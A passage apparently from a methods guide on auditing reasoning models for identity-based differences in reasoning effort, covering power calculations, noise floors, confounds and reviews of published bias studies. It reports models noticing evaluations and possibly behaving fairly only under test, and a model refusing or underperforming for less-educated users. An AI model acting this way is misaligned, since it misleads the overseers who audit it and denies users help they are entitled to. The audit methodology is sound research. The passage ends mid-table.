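Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used a simpler model of this kind for word-sorting tasks that fit or contradict stereotypes. They modelled raw token counts, with task type as a fixed effect and 20 prompt wordings as random effects. Rounded counts, such as o3-mini's multiples of 64, matter little for large gaps but could distort log counts for very short reasoning.

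Leaving out the random effects would make the audit's results look more certain than they are. Running one report a hundred times provides a lot of information about that report but little about reports in general. In the pain study, the smallest p-value possible from a test across six cases was 2/64, or 0.031. Even that result would not remain significant after correction for seven comparisons, however many times the researchers ran each case.

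Auditors should take the same care with names. When Kim and colleagues switched from random to fixed name effects, their estimates for race and gender changed by 40 to 3,000 percent, which suggests that the apparent effects depended on a few names.

### How many runs and reports

Suppose the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, is 0.4 in log tokens, an assumption that the pilot should replace with a real estimate. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent gap, so δ is 0.0488. If runs were the only source of variation, each identity would need

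runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 1,050

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Because δ is squared, detecting a gap of 2.5 percent would take about four times as many runs as detecting a gap of 5 percent.

The gap probably also varies between reports. If it has a standard deviation τ across n reports, and each report has r runs per identity, the standard error of the average gap is given by

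SE² = τ²/n + 2σ²/(nr)

More runs per report shrink only the second term. To detect the 5 percent gap, SE has to be no more than 0.0488 ÷ 2.80, or about 0.0174. With τ = 0.1, the requirements are:

| Runs per report and identity | Reports needed | Total runs per identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| 5 | 244 | 1,220 |
| 10 | 139 | 1,390 |
| 20 | 86 | 1,720 |
| 50 | 55 | 2,750 |

Even with unlimited runs, the audit would need at least 33 reports. Ten runs per report is a reasonable compromise when good reports are hard to find, and it also lets the auditor estimate how much the gap varies between reports. With 139 reports, testing the two identities requires 2,780 requests, and a baseline with ten runs per report adds 1,390.

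These figures assume that all names within a group have the same effect. If their effects vary with standard deviation ν and each group has m names, SE² increases by 2ν²/m. With ν = 0.03 and twenty names per group, the audit needs 197 reports instead of 139. With five names per group, no number of reports would be enough.

Testing whether the gap differs between flawed and sound reports means comparing two gaps, each estimated from half the runs. Detecting a 5 percent difference between them therefore takes about four times as many runs as detecting a 5 percent gap across all reports.

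### Why absolute differences mislead

Chance variation alone keeps the average absolute difference between two identities above zero, and the result can look like a large effect.

Let X and Y be the log token counts of two independent runs, drawn from normal distributions with the same mean and the same standard deviation σ. Their difference, D, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ√2. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so

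E|D| = σ√2 × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

The standard deviation of |D| is

√(2σ² − 4σ²/π) ≈ 0.85σ

The mean absolute difference divided by its standard deviation is 1.32. By a common convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. With σ = 0.4, the mean absolute difference in log tokens is 0.45, so the longer of two runs typically has about 57 percent more tokens than the shorter, even if the names have no effect. Averaging ten runs per identity before taking the difference reduces this to about 15 percent, but the ratio stays at 1.32. An auditor who tested 139 such absolute differences against zero would get a t-statistic of about 15.6, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the names matter even if they don't.

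The signed differences in this example average zero, which is correct. Taking the absolute value after averaging causes less bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swapped details such as gender in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. It found that the absolute standardized effect averaged about 0.09 with 100 respondents and no true effect.

Comparing more than two groups makes the problem worse. Among six runs with no true differences, the highest and lowest differ by 2.53σ on average, 2.25 times the average difference between two runs. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* divided the spread across six identities by the difference between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and interpreted this as substantial disparity. The published version compares the spread with noise from six runs.

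Yes-or-no measures have a similar weakness. Suppose a model catches a planted flaw in 50 percent of runs under men's names and 60 percent under women's. A run under a man's name and a run under a woman's name will disagree 50 percent of the time. But two runs under men's names also disagree 50 percent of the time, and two under women's names disagree 48 percent of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected disagreement between groups equals the average of these two same-group rates, or noise floors, plus the square of the true difference. Here that is 49 percent plus 1, so a ten-point gap in detection raises disagreement by only one point.

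A signed comparison detects such a gap much more easily if it mostly favours the same identity. In their simulations with 300 cases, a signed test detected a ten-point shift 94 percent of the time. When the shift favoured one identity in half the cases and the other in the rest, the test detected it only 5 percent of the time. The auditor should also report τ, because a large τ can reveal opposite gaps that cancel in the average.

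### Comparing the gap with the noise floor

To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the auditor can swap the "woman" and "man" labels at random within the twenty pairs of names, recalculate the gap, and repeat this 10,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of the recalculated gaps are at least as large as the observed gap, in either direction, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each recalculation uses the same reports, names and number of runs as the observed gap, which avoids the mistake in the *AgentFairBench* draft.

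The auditor should report the gap as a percentage of tokens. Dividing it by the noise, as many effect-size measures do, can make a trivial gap look large in a model that barely varies. *AgentFairBench* set aside six of its results for this reason.

### When the audit finds no gap

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the gap is small or that the audit was too imprecise to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes these cases. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses the largest gap that would not matter, such as 5 percent. The test shows equivalence if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin.

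With 139 reports and the assumptions above, a measured gap of 1 percent would have a 90 percent interval from −1.8 to 3.9 percent, which is within the margin. If the measured gap were 3 percent, the interval would run from 0.1 to 6.0 percent and extend beyond the margin. The audit would then be inconclusive, because a 3 percent gap wouldn't be statistically significant at the 5 percent level either. If the true gap were zero, an audit of this size would have about a 75 percent chance of showing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take 152 reports.

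The choice of equivalence margin can decide the result. In the pain study's main cases, all 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within half a point on the ten-point scale. For opioid offers, only 170 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 5 percentage points. Effort has no standard margin, and each measure needs its own because a 5 percent difference in tokens may matter less than one missed error in twenty.

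### Several outcomes and a registered plan

An audit with four independent outcomes and no true gaps has about a 19 percent chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level. With twenty outcomes, the chance is 64 percent. The Holm correction keeps this chance to at most 5 percent by testing the p-values from smallest to largest against stricter thresholds. With four outcomes, the smallest has to be at most 0.05/4, the next 0.05/3 and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400, only the first is significant, because 0.020 is greater than 0.05/3, which is about 0.0167.

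This works only if the auditor decides in advance which outcomes count. Registering a dated plan before data collection makes that decision public. The plan should name the main outcomes, the margins, the number of runs and the rules for excluding responses. It should also fix the analysis code, including its random numbers. Young and Matthews saw one corrected p-value fall from 0.064 to 0.044 between two interim analyses, although its data had not changed. Adding another model had changed the random numbers in the test, so they gave each comparison its own fixed sequence.

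Plans still have to change sometimes. Kim and colleagues registered theirs, but had to replace a model that its provider retired during data collection. They reported this and two other departures from the plan. *AgentFairBench* changed which results it grouped together for correction after its researchers realized that some came from overlapping data. It reports that four results survive correction under the new rule and six under the original, so readers can judge how much the change mattered.

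## What could explain an effort gap other than bias?

Even when a name clearly changes how much a model reasons, the cause may not be the race or gender the auditor meant it to signal. An auditor can test most other explanations with an extra control, because each predicts a different pattern.

### What else a name conveys

*The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (Fryer and Levitt, 2003) examined more than 16 million California births from 1961 to 2000. Black and White parents chose fairly similar names in the 1960s, but within about seven years in the early 1970s many Black parents switched to distinctive ones. A distinctively Black name therefore gives some evidence of a person's age as well as their race. For people born in the last two decades of the data, it is also a strong signal of socioeconomic status.

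Comparing certain names can separate race from class. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) uses New York birth records in which about 92 percent of boys named DaQuan, and the same share of boys named Jabari, had Black mothers. But only 13 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57 percent of the Jabaris' mothers. If class explains an effort gap, a model should put different amounts of effort into reports by DaQuan and Jabari. If race explains it, the effort should be the same for both, but different for reports under White names whose bearers have similarly educated mothers.

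This control may also weaken the race cue. In a survey of 7,881 people, Gaddis found that names favoured by highly educated Black mothers were less likely to be perceived as Black. A smaller gap for Jabari could therefore mean that the model missed the race cue, so the auditor should ask the model, in separate conversations, what race and what class it associates with each name. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models perceived the names, and acknowledge that weak perception could have shrunk the differences they were looking for.

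Models differ far more in the class they infer from names than in the race they infer. In *AgentFairBench*, every model identified the intended race of the names, but one classified 93 percent of the Black names as lower-status and Qwen classified none of them that way, compared with 56 percent for people. The same list of names can thus test race and class together in one model and mostly race in another. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) also distinguishes a model's associations from their effect on its decisions, since a model may link a surname to an elite university without using that link when it makes a decision.

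Stating everyone's education only partly removes the differences in social class that names suggest. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, told 1,858 people that a named person had a high school, state university or Ivy League degree. People still placed Black names in a lower class than White names with the same degree, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League degrees. For nationality, the equivalent control is to state that every author was born and educated in the same country.

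A model may still be biased even if class explains the effort gap. American employers are not allowed to make assumptions about racial differences in qualities that an application leaves out. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) therefore counts such assumptions as statistical discrimination. A model that infers poverty from a Black name and then skims the report would be doing much the same thing.

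### Rare names and extra tokens

Rare names tend to split into more tokens than common ones. If one author's name takes four more tokens than another's and the model writes it 12 times while reasoning, that adds 48 tokens, or about 3 percent of a 1,500-token trace. This is a large part of the 5 percent gap an auditor might be looking for. If name length explains the gap, the gap should grow with the number of mentions and disappear when the auditor replaces every name with the same marker before counting. When the reasoning is hidden, the auditor has to choose names of equal token length in advance.

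Matching names in this way narrows the question, because an audit limited to common names leaves out many of the people it is meant to represent. Fryer and Levitt found that nearly 30 percent of Black girls born in California received a name that no other child born there that year had, compared with 5 percent of White girls.

Rarity may also change how a model treats a name, beyond the extra tokens the name takes up. An and Rudinger's *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) links token length and demographic associations to unequal treatment of first names in questions about social situations. An auditor can separate the two by adding rare White names and invented names of the same length. If "Velnor Bennett" produces the same gap as a rare Black name, unfamiliarity is the better explanation.

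*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) used nonsense words as this kind of control for models that rank search results. Swapping names changed the scores substantially, but the paper found only limited evidence that the sensitivity was specific to identity. It warns that this doesn't prove the models are fair, because a person whose name lowers their ranking is worse off whatever the cause.

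### Reasoning about the author or about the test

A model can also use tokens reasoning that the author's background shouldn't matter. This may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the reverse of the usual pattern in Lee and Lai's word-sorting tasks. Such reasoning lengthens the trace without adding checks, so evidence coverage should stay the same. An auditor who can read the trace should find the extra tokens in the passages about the author. An equally conspicuous but irrelevant detail, such as the author's beekeeping hobby, is a useful placebo.

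The cue may also make the model suspect a test. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied how Claude's behaviour changes with its user's identity. In their main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in only 1.5 percent of 14,066 trials. When they described invented users as people who test Claude for misaligned behaviour, it did so in as many as 48 percent of trials for some of those users. A credential can therefore lengthen reasoning because it sounds like part of an experiment.

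Suspicion of being tested can hide a gap as well as create one, because a model that recognises a bias test may treat the names equally only during the test. The model's reasoning won't reliably reveal this. In the latest GPT and Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tested, the user's identity or an evaluation came up in fewer than 3 percent of reasoning traces, but the models' answers still shifted with the user. A better check is to run the same reports in both a bare template and a realistic file with a letterhead and an ordinary covering note. If the gap differs between the two, the audit's appearance is affecting its result.

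### Refusals and missing answers

Refusals are short, so a difference in refusal rates can look like a difference in effort. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus, a 2024 model, refused almost 11 percent of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English, and 3.61 percent when there was no biography.

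If a completed review takes 1,500 tokens and a refusal takes 100, the same refusal rates would produce averages of about 1,346 and 1,449 tokens. That is a gap of 7 percent, even if the model put the same effort into every review it completed. The auditor should therefore report the refusal rate separately, and give average tokens both for all requests and for completed reviews.

Missing answers can also hide unusually high effort. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude to estimate its chance of solving a difficult problem. In about 3 percent of trials it gave no estimate, sometimes because it tried to solve the problem instead, even writing and running programs. The researchers excluded these trials and found no sign that such trials were more common for some users than others. An effort audit should keep the token counts from such runs, as it should for reviews cut off at the length limit.

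### Verdicts that take longer to justify

Rejecting a report may take more explanation than accepting it. If a name makes rejection more likely, reviews under that name will be longer even if the model reads every report equally closely. If this explains the effort gap, the gap should be larger on reports where the verdict gap is larger.

Comparing only reviews that reached the same verdict can create a false effort gap, because the name affects which reports receive each verdict. Suppose a third of the reports are strong, a third borderline and a third weak. Under either name, the model uses 1,000 tokens on a strong report, 2,000 on a borderline one and 1,500 on a weak one, but it accepts borderline reports under name A and rejects them under name B. Accepted reports then average 1,500 tokens under A and 1,000 under B, while rejected reports average 1,500 under A and 1,750 under B, even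 though the name doesn't change the effort used on any report.

| Average reasoning tokens | Name A | Name B |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Accepted reports | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Rejected reports | 1,500 | 1,750 |

The true effort gap is zero, but the model seems to spend more effort on A among accepted reports and more on B among rejected ones. Controlling for the verdict in a regression causes the same problem.

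Starting with the gap across all reports is safer. The auditor can then use one set of runs to find the reports that get the same verdict under both names, and a fresh set to measure effort on those reports. Any remaining gap can't come from different verdicts, but the result applies only to reports that aren't close calls. The auditor can also assign the verdict by asking the model to argue for rejection under both names, then check whether the justifications differ in length.

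### A first guess that conflicts with the evidence

A model may also reason for longer because the evidence contradicts its first guess. Dang, Li and colleagues tested this in *The First Impression Problem* (ICLR 2026), using questions with definite answers. To find the model's first guess, they had it answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then measured the distance between these quick answers and the answer it reached by reasoning normally. This distance is the average absolute difference for numerical questions and the share of quick answers that differ for multiple-choice questions.

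They split the questions in half by this distance. Across three models and three sets of questions (counting characters, logic and competition mathematics), reasoning was 21 to 43 percent longer in the half with the larger distance. Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning, but the models took about equally long to reach their first complete answer in both halves. The extra tokens came after that answer, while the model kept reconsidering it.

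Two experiments on one open model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, tested whether the guess causes the doubting. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had produced an answer in its reasoning. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31 to 54 percent. Accuracy hardly changed on the counting tasks and rose on the harder ones, although the largest rise, from 36.7 to 46.7 percent, was three more correct answers out of 30. Deleting the question removes both whatever prompts the guess and the facts a model would need for a genuine recheck, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that the guess caused the doubting.

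In their second experiment, Dang and colleagues used training to change the model's first guesses. They took 500 counting questions on which its quick answers were close to its final ones, and trained it on 50 paraphrases of a wrong answer to each. Its reasoning on those questions then averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on wrong answers to other questions. For 500 questions with poor first guesses, training on the right answers shortened the reasoning to 412 tokens, compared with 601 after training on right answers to other questions. This is stronger evidence that the first guess affects how long the model reasons, though the training may also change what the model knows when it reasons.

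An identity cue could act through such a guess, though these experiments did not include identity cues. Suppose a model expects a score of 8 when it sees a professor's name and 5 when it sees a student's. If the report is flawed and deserves a 4, it is further from the professor's expected score, so the model would reason longer about the professor's version. If the report is excellent and deserves a 9, the model would reason longer about the student's. The gap would reverse with the quality of the evidence, as it would for the human reviewer who rechecks only surprising results.

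To test this, an auditor can turn reasoning off and ask for an immediate score many times under each name. If the quick scores are the same for both names, this explanation fails. If they differ, the distance between quick and final scores should also predict reasoning length among reports under a single name. With an open model, the auditor could also delete only the author's name once the model has reached a provisional score. These tests work for scores but not for whole reviews, because a first guess is not yet well defined for open-ended tasks, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge.

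### Would the gap change sign with the acceptance threshold?

The attention model of Bartoš and colleagues predicts a different reversal, in which the group with the better reputation gets more attention when few applicants are accepted and less when most are. This prediction has not yet been tested in language models. To test it, an auditor could tell a language model to recommend only the best tenth of reports in some requests and all but the worst tenth in others, while keeping the reports and names the same.

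The attention model is hard to apply here because a language model has no obvious equivalent of the time a landlord gives up to read an applicant's website. The whole report is already in its input, and it loses nothing by generating more tokens. The most likely substitute is a habit learned in training. Some of the training methods that Dang and colleagues review reward shorter reasoning, which could teach a language model to stop when more reasoning rarely changes the answer. The effort setting might then affect how readily it stops. If so, the gap should be largest at a middle setting and small at the extremes, as the attention model predicts for employers reading résumés.

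A change of sign wouldn't be enough to confirm the attention model. Davidson found that models reason longer about close decisions. If a name shifts the score a model would give, moving the threshold also changes which author's report scores closer to it, even when the model has read both in full. To rule this out, the auditor can show the model only the author's name and a short abstract, keep the report and its data in separate files, and limit how many files the model can open. The model then chooses what to open before it sees the evidence, as the Czech landlords did.

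### Heckman's critique and Neumark's reply

Audits of people face an older objection, which the economist James Heckman developed with Peter Siegelman and restated on his own. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, argued that audits can find discrimination where none exists and can hide it where it does. The problem comes from qualities that an application doesn't show. Suppose an employer accepts an applicant when the quality on the résumé, q, plus these unseen qualities exceeds a threshold, c. If the unseen qualities average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

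probability of acceptance = Φ((q + γ − c)/σ)

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given point and γ is any penalty the employer applies to a group. Let the penalty be zero and the threshold be 0, and suppose the employer believes that σ is 1.5 for one group and 1 for the other. With weak résumés (q = −1), the employer accepts 25 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second. With strong résumés (q = 1), the figures are 75 and 84 percent. The employer applies the same standard to everyone, but the audit finds a gap whose direction depends on the quality of the résumés the researcher happened to write. Heckman points out that audits rarely report this quality level.

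Neumark's solution is to vary the quality of the résumés. When σ is larger, a better résumé raises the chance of acceptance by less, at least near the threshold. Comparing this effect between the two groups therefore gives an estimate of how much σ differs, which makes it possible to estimate γ. With Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback data, the method gives a spread of unseen qualities 15 to 37 percent higher for Black names, though the difference could be due to chance. After this correction, the estimated penalty for a Black name is 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points instead of about 3, with wide margins of error.

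In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to the ten experiments with suitable data. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign.

The correction assumes that a given qualification is worth the same to the employer regardless of the applicant's group. That assumption fails if employers stop reading when they see a Black name, because the later qualifications then count for less. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants. Neumark suggests this may reflect a wider spread of unseen qualities, while under the attention explanation it reflects unread résumés. Callbacks can't distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason to measure effort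 directly.

How far this critique applies to a language model depends on what the model is judging. The auditor writes the whole input, so there are no unintended differences between testers, but the model can still make assumptions about what the input omits. In a hiring audit, the input omits most of what matters, such as how well the person will do the job, so the critique applies almost in full. It applies less to a review of a bus-lane report, because the report includes the table and the calculations, which leaves the model much less to assume.

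The choice of outcome matters too, because the critique depends on a yes-or-no decision with a threshold. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as price quotes, and the average number of reasoning tokens is also continuous. Whether a model reasons at all, or catches a planted flaw, is a yes-or-no outcome, so the auditor should test it using reports with several levels and kinds of flaw. The critique limits what the auditor can say about why the cue changed the model's behaviour, and about reports of a different quality, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finding that the cue changed the behaviour.

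### The author and the user

A model's input often identifies who is asking as well as who wrote the evidence, and the two can have different effects. A model may give a beginner more explanation or an expert more detail without examining the evidence any differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the model's input. Zhong and colleagues used this to present Claude with the same tasks from 280 different users. The users were well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

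Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned more often for the well-known AI people than for ordinary users, by 4 percentage points on a question about its own behaviour and by 10 points on borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers slightly more harshly for the well-known people, by 0.11 points out of 10. GLM-5.2, which always reasons, used 25 to 93 more tokens for them on average, depending on the task and the email address.

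Comparing a famous researcher with an invented colleague at the same laboratory isolates the effect of recognizing the person, and comparing the invented colleague with an ordinary user isolates the effect of the employer. On confidence and grading, the invented colleagues shifted Claude's answers in the same direction as the famous researchers, but by less. Most of the shift in Claude's confidence remained with reasoning turned off, so the extra reasoning did not explain all of the changes.

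An audit prompt that begins "Please review my report" and ends with Laura Bennett's name makes her both author and user. If the model writes more, it may be explaining more to her or trying to please her. Auditors can test this by varying the two roles separately, for example by having an editor send Laura's report in some requests and Laura send someone else's in others. If the gap depends on who sends the report rather than who wrote it, the model is tailoring its response to the user.

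On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models tested by Poole-Dayan and colleagues were less accurate for users described as less educated. Claude refused some questions for these users that it answered correctly for others, in one case because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A model can therefore withhold work because of who is asking, but these results don't show how the same model would treat a report written by someone with little education.

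### When a credential counts as evidence

Whether an effort gap between a professor and a student is a bias depends partly on whether the credential is evidence of the work's quality. The case for using the credential is strongest for claims that a reviewer can't check from the report alone. For example, nothing in the bus-lane report proves that anyone stood at the stop and timed the buses. If 5 percent of professors' field measurements and 20 percent of students' had serious errors, a request for the original records would be four times as likely to expose an error by a student. A reviewer with limited time would then have good reason to send more of these requests to students.

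A cue can be informative and still be unacceptable to use. Fryer and Levitt argue that distinctively Black names are correlated with family background that may predict productivity even after an employer has read the résumé, so screening by name may be "efficient (albeit illegal)". A doctorate in transport statistics is more directly related to the work than a name is, and its holder had to earn it. An employer's prestige falls in between, because it reflects past performance but also access and luck.

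The case against using credentials is strongest when the model can check the claim itself. An average of 3 minutes reported as 4 is wrong whoever calculated it, and once the model has recalculated the average, the author's title adds nothing. Unequal checking can also produce records that seem to justify it. Suppose professors and students both make errors in 10 of every 100 figures, and a model checks all of the students' figures but only half of the professors'. For every 100 figures from each group, it will find 10 errors by students and about 5 by professors, so its records will make professors look twice as accurate.

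An auditor can test how a model uses credentials by including both field measurements and arithmetic in every report. A model that treats credentials only as information about reliability should ask students for more evidence about their measurements than it asks professors, but check everyone's arithmetic equally. A model that defers to status will also skip checking the professor's arithmetic. The extra questions about fieldwork are justified only if students' measurements are less reliable, and establishing that requires checking both groups' reports equally thoroughly.

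## Do models reason longer when the identity changes?

Models can reason longer when the user's identity changes. Zhong and colleagues found that GLM-5.2 used more reasoning tokens when the user was a well-known figure in AI. It is unclear whether changing the identity of the evidence's author or subject has the same effect. A limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no study that reports reasoning tokens for identical documents under swapped identities. The closest substitute is the word-sorting experiment by Lee and Lai, in which four of five models usually reasoned longer when they had to sort words against a stereotype.

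### Sorting words against a stereotype

Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to measure how readily people link social groups with ideas. In the version about race, people sort faces and words using two keys. At first, White faces share one key with pleasant words and Black faces share the other with unpleasant words, and later the pairings switch. If someone is slower after the switch, psychologists infer that the original pairings came more easily.

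For models, the number of reasoning tokens takes the place of response time. Each prompt listed words for two groups, such as men and women, and two categories, such as career and family. It then gave a rule for pairing them. The stereotype-consistent rule required the model to put men with career and women with family, and the inconsistent rule reversed these pairings. Finally, the prompt gave one word, such as "Steve", and asked for its category.

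The experiment had ten tests. Three paired White and Black Americans' names with pleasant and unpleasant words, three paired men and women with work or school subjects, and one compared young and old people's names. The other three covered flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, and mental and physical illness, and had nothing to do with race, gender or age. The tests used 323 words, each in 20 differently worded prompts under both rules, which makes 12,920 requests. Lee and Lai sent that many to each of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet through online services, and ran two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, on their own computers.

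The table gives their effect sizes, which are differences in average tokens divided by the standard deviation:

effect size = (average under the inconsistent rule − average under the consistent rule) ÷ pooled standard deviation

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
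| Race, version 1 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Race, version 2 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Race, version 3 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Gender, career and family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Gender, mathematics and arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.74 |
| Gender, science and arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| Mental and physical illness | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
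| Young and old people | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The race effects were large only in o3-mini, whose average token count rose by 58 to 66 percent under the inconsistent rule (from 330 to 522 tokens in the first version). In DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, the increases were 3 to 18 percent.

Two of the age results need correcting. The paper marks Qwen-3 8B's difference as significant, but it is only 23 tokens, with a standard error of 27. DeepSeek-R1's effect size should probably be 0.46, based on the paper's averages and standard deviations.

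Lee and Lai sent each combination of word, wording and rule only once, so their main data contain no exact repeats for estimating a noise floor. But they collected most of the DeepSeek-R1 data twice. The difference on the career test was 32 tokens in the main round and 37 in the earlier one, while on the age test it was 25 and 9. Differences of 10 or 15 tokens in that model therefore deserve some caution.

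### Why the inconsistent rule took longer

Lee and Lai attribute the extra tokens to conflict with patterns the models learned in training. A model that has often seen men's names near words about careers may first associate "Steve" with "career", then have to go back to a rule that pairs the name with "family". Dang and colleagues studied a similar conflict, between a first guess and the evidence. Lee and Lai's account also explains why the largest effect in each of these four models came from insects or weapons, since models can learn that wasps are unpleasant as easily as they learn a stereotype about people.

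The explanation is plausible but untested. When Lee and Lai analysed the topics in the reasoning text, the only one they could interpret was bias and stereotyping, which rarely came up in models other than Claude.

The o3-mini figures are also coarse, because OpenAI reported every count as a multiple of 64. If the counts were rounded up, as Lee and Lai assume, true counts of 24 and 63 would both appear as 64, while 65 would appear as 128. They argue that this matters little because it affects both rules equally and the effects are large. But on the career test the average rose from 70 to 99 tokens, less than half of a 64-token block. The rise shows that more responses reached a higher block, but doesn't show much about how many tokens a typical response gained. On flowers and instruments, the averages under the consistent rule were below 64, which is possible only if some reported counts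 were zero. Part of o3-mini's difference may therefore come from whether it reasoned at all.

### Claude's reversal

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned longer under the stereotype-consistent rule in all the race and gender tests. On the career test, it averaged 280 tokens when the rule paired men with career and 213 when the rule paired men with family. Lee and Lai think safety training is the likely cause, since it could make Claude hesitate when told to apply a stereotype. Claude's refusals fit this explanation, because 84 percent came under the consistent rule, whereas 85 percent of o3-mini's came under the inconsistent rule.

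Recognising the test does not explain the reversal. Claude's reasoning contained the term "IAT" in 1,672 responses, but 1,231 of those were under the inconsistent rule, where Claude generally used fewer tokens on race. The term appeared only twice in the three gender tests, which had the largest reversals. Lee and Lai do not settle on a cause for the reversal.

The reversal on race is less reliable than the one on gender. Claude refused 47 percent of the race requests, and the main analysis excludes refusals. The published totals imply that Claude refused about four in five race requests under the consistent rule and one in seven under the inconsistent rule. The analysis therefore compares a small and probably unusual set of responses under the consistent rule with most of the responses under the inconsistent rule.

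The paper gives the same effect size and confidence interval for the first race test with and without refusals. Including them should change the result, because they would nearly double the number of responses and they used more tokens than ordinary answers. The gender tests don't have this problem, because Claude refused only 13 of those 1,920 requests.

### Why this is not an effort gap

Sorting words under instruction is not weighing evidence. The prompt contains no report or résumé to examine, and the rule dictates the correct answer. The experiment also compares rules, whereas an effort gap compares identities. Suppose a model uses these numbers of tokens to sort two names:

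| | Consistent rule | Inconsistent rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad | 200 | 220 | 210 |
| Jamal | 200 | 220 | 210 |

The inconsistent rule adds 20 tokens, but effort doesn't differ between the names. Lee and Lai report averages by rule, not by name. They released the reasoning text from four of the models, so other researchers could calculate averages by name. Those averages would still show only how long a model takes to sort a name.

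The experiment supports the narrower inference that when a task links a group to an idea, a conflict with a familiar association can lengthen a model's reasoning. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a model would reason longer about a report that is surprisingly good or bad for its supposed author. But the experiment doesn't establish that this happens, or that any group's work gets a closer examination overall.

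### Token counts that could be sorted by identity

In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, a November 2026 revision of his content-moderation study, Davidson (2025) recorded most of the data needed for a direct test. He randomly varied the race and gender of each post's author, along with the language and topic, and counted reasoning tokens for about 27,800 pairs of posts in six models. His main results again concern the language and do not include token counts by the author's race or gender.

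The experiment is large enough to detect a fairly small gap. If a quarter of the pairs had two Black authors and another quarter had two White authors, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 2 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 6 percent in Qwen 3.5 9B, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because the author's race can be relevant to this task. When a post used a slur that some Black Americans have reclaimed, Gemini's summaries sometimes discussed how the slur's meaning depends on the speaker.

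Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, ran something closer to an identity-swapped audit. They turned records from three public datasets into short descriptions of people and asked three open models a yes-or-no question about each person. The questions were whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend within two years or would miss their next credit card payment. Each description had two versions that differed only in the person's sex (for income and credit) or race (for reoffending). Each model answered with reasoning on and with it off.

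Pan and colleagues don't report token counts by identity either, although their analysis divided each reasoning trace into ten parts with equal numbers of tokens. They have released all the models' outputs, so anyone could calculate an effort gap from more than 80,000 traces. That would still be an audit of guesses based on a few facts, with one run per version and no placebo cue.

The length of the visible answer is a poor substitute for these counts because it leaves out any reasoning before the answer. In the résumé experiment by Keita and colleagues, average answer length differed by at most 1.3 words between the four versions of a résumé, but they had asked for no more than three sentences, which left little room for a difference. *Bias in the Tails* found that names changed the length of sentences in résumé summaries by less than 0.71 tokens.

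### Does reasoning make decisions more even?

If reasoning reduced disparities, giving one group less of it would be an obvious disadvantage. Pan and colleagues found that it mostly made the two versions of a person less likely to get the same answer. Their 41,404 usable pairs divide as follows:

| | Same answer with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer without reasoning** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
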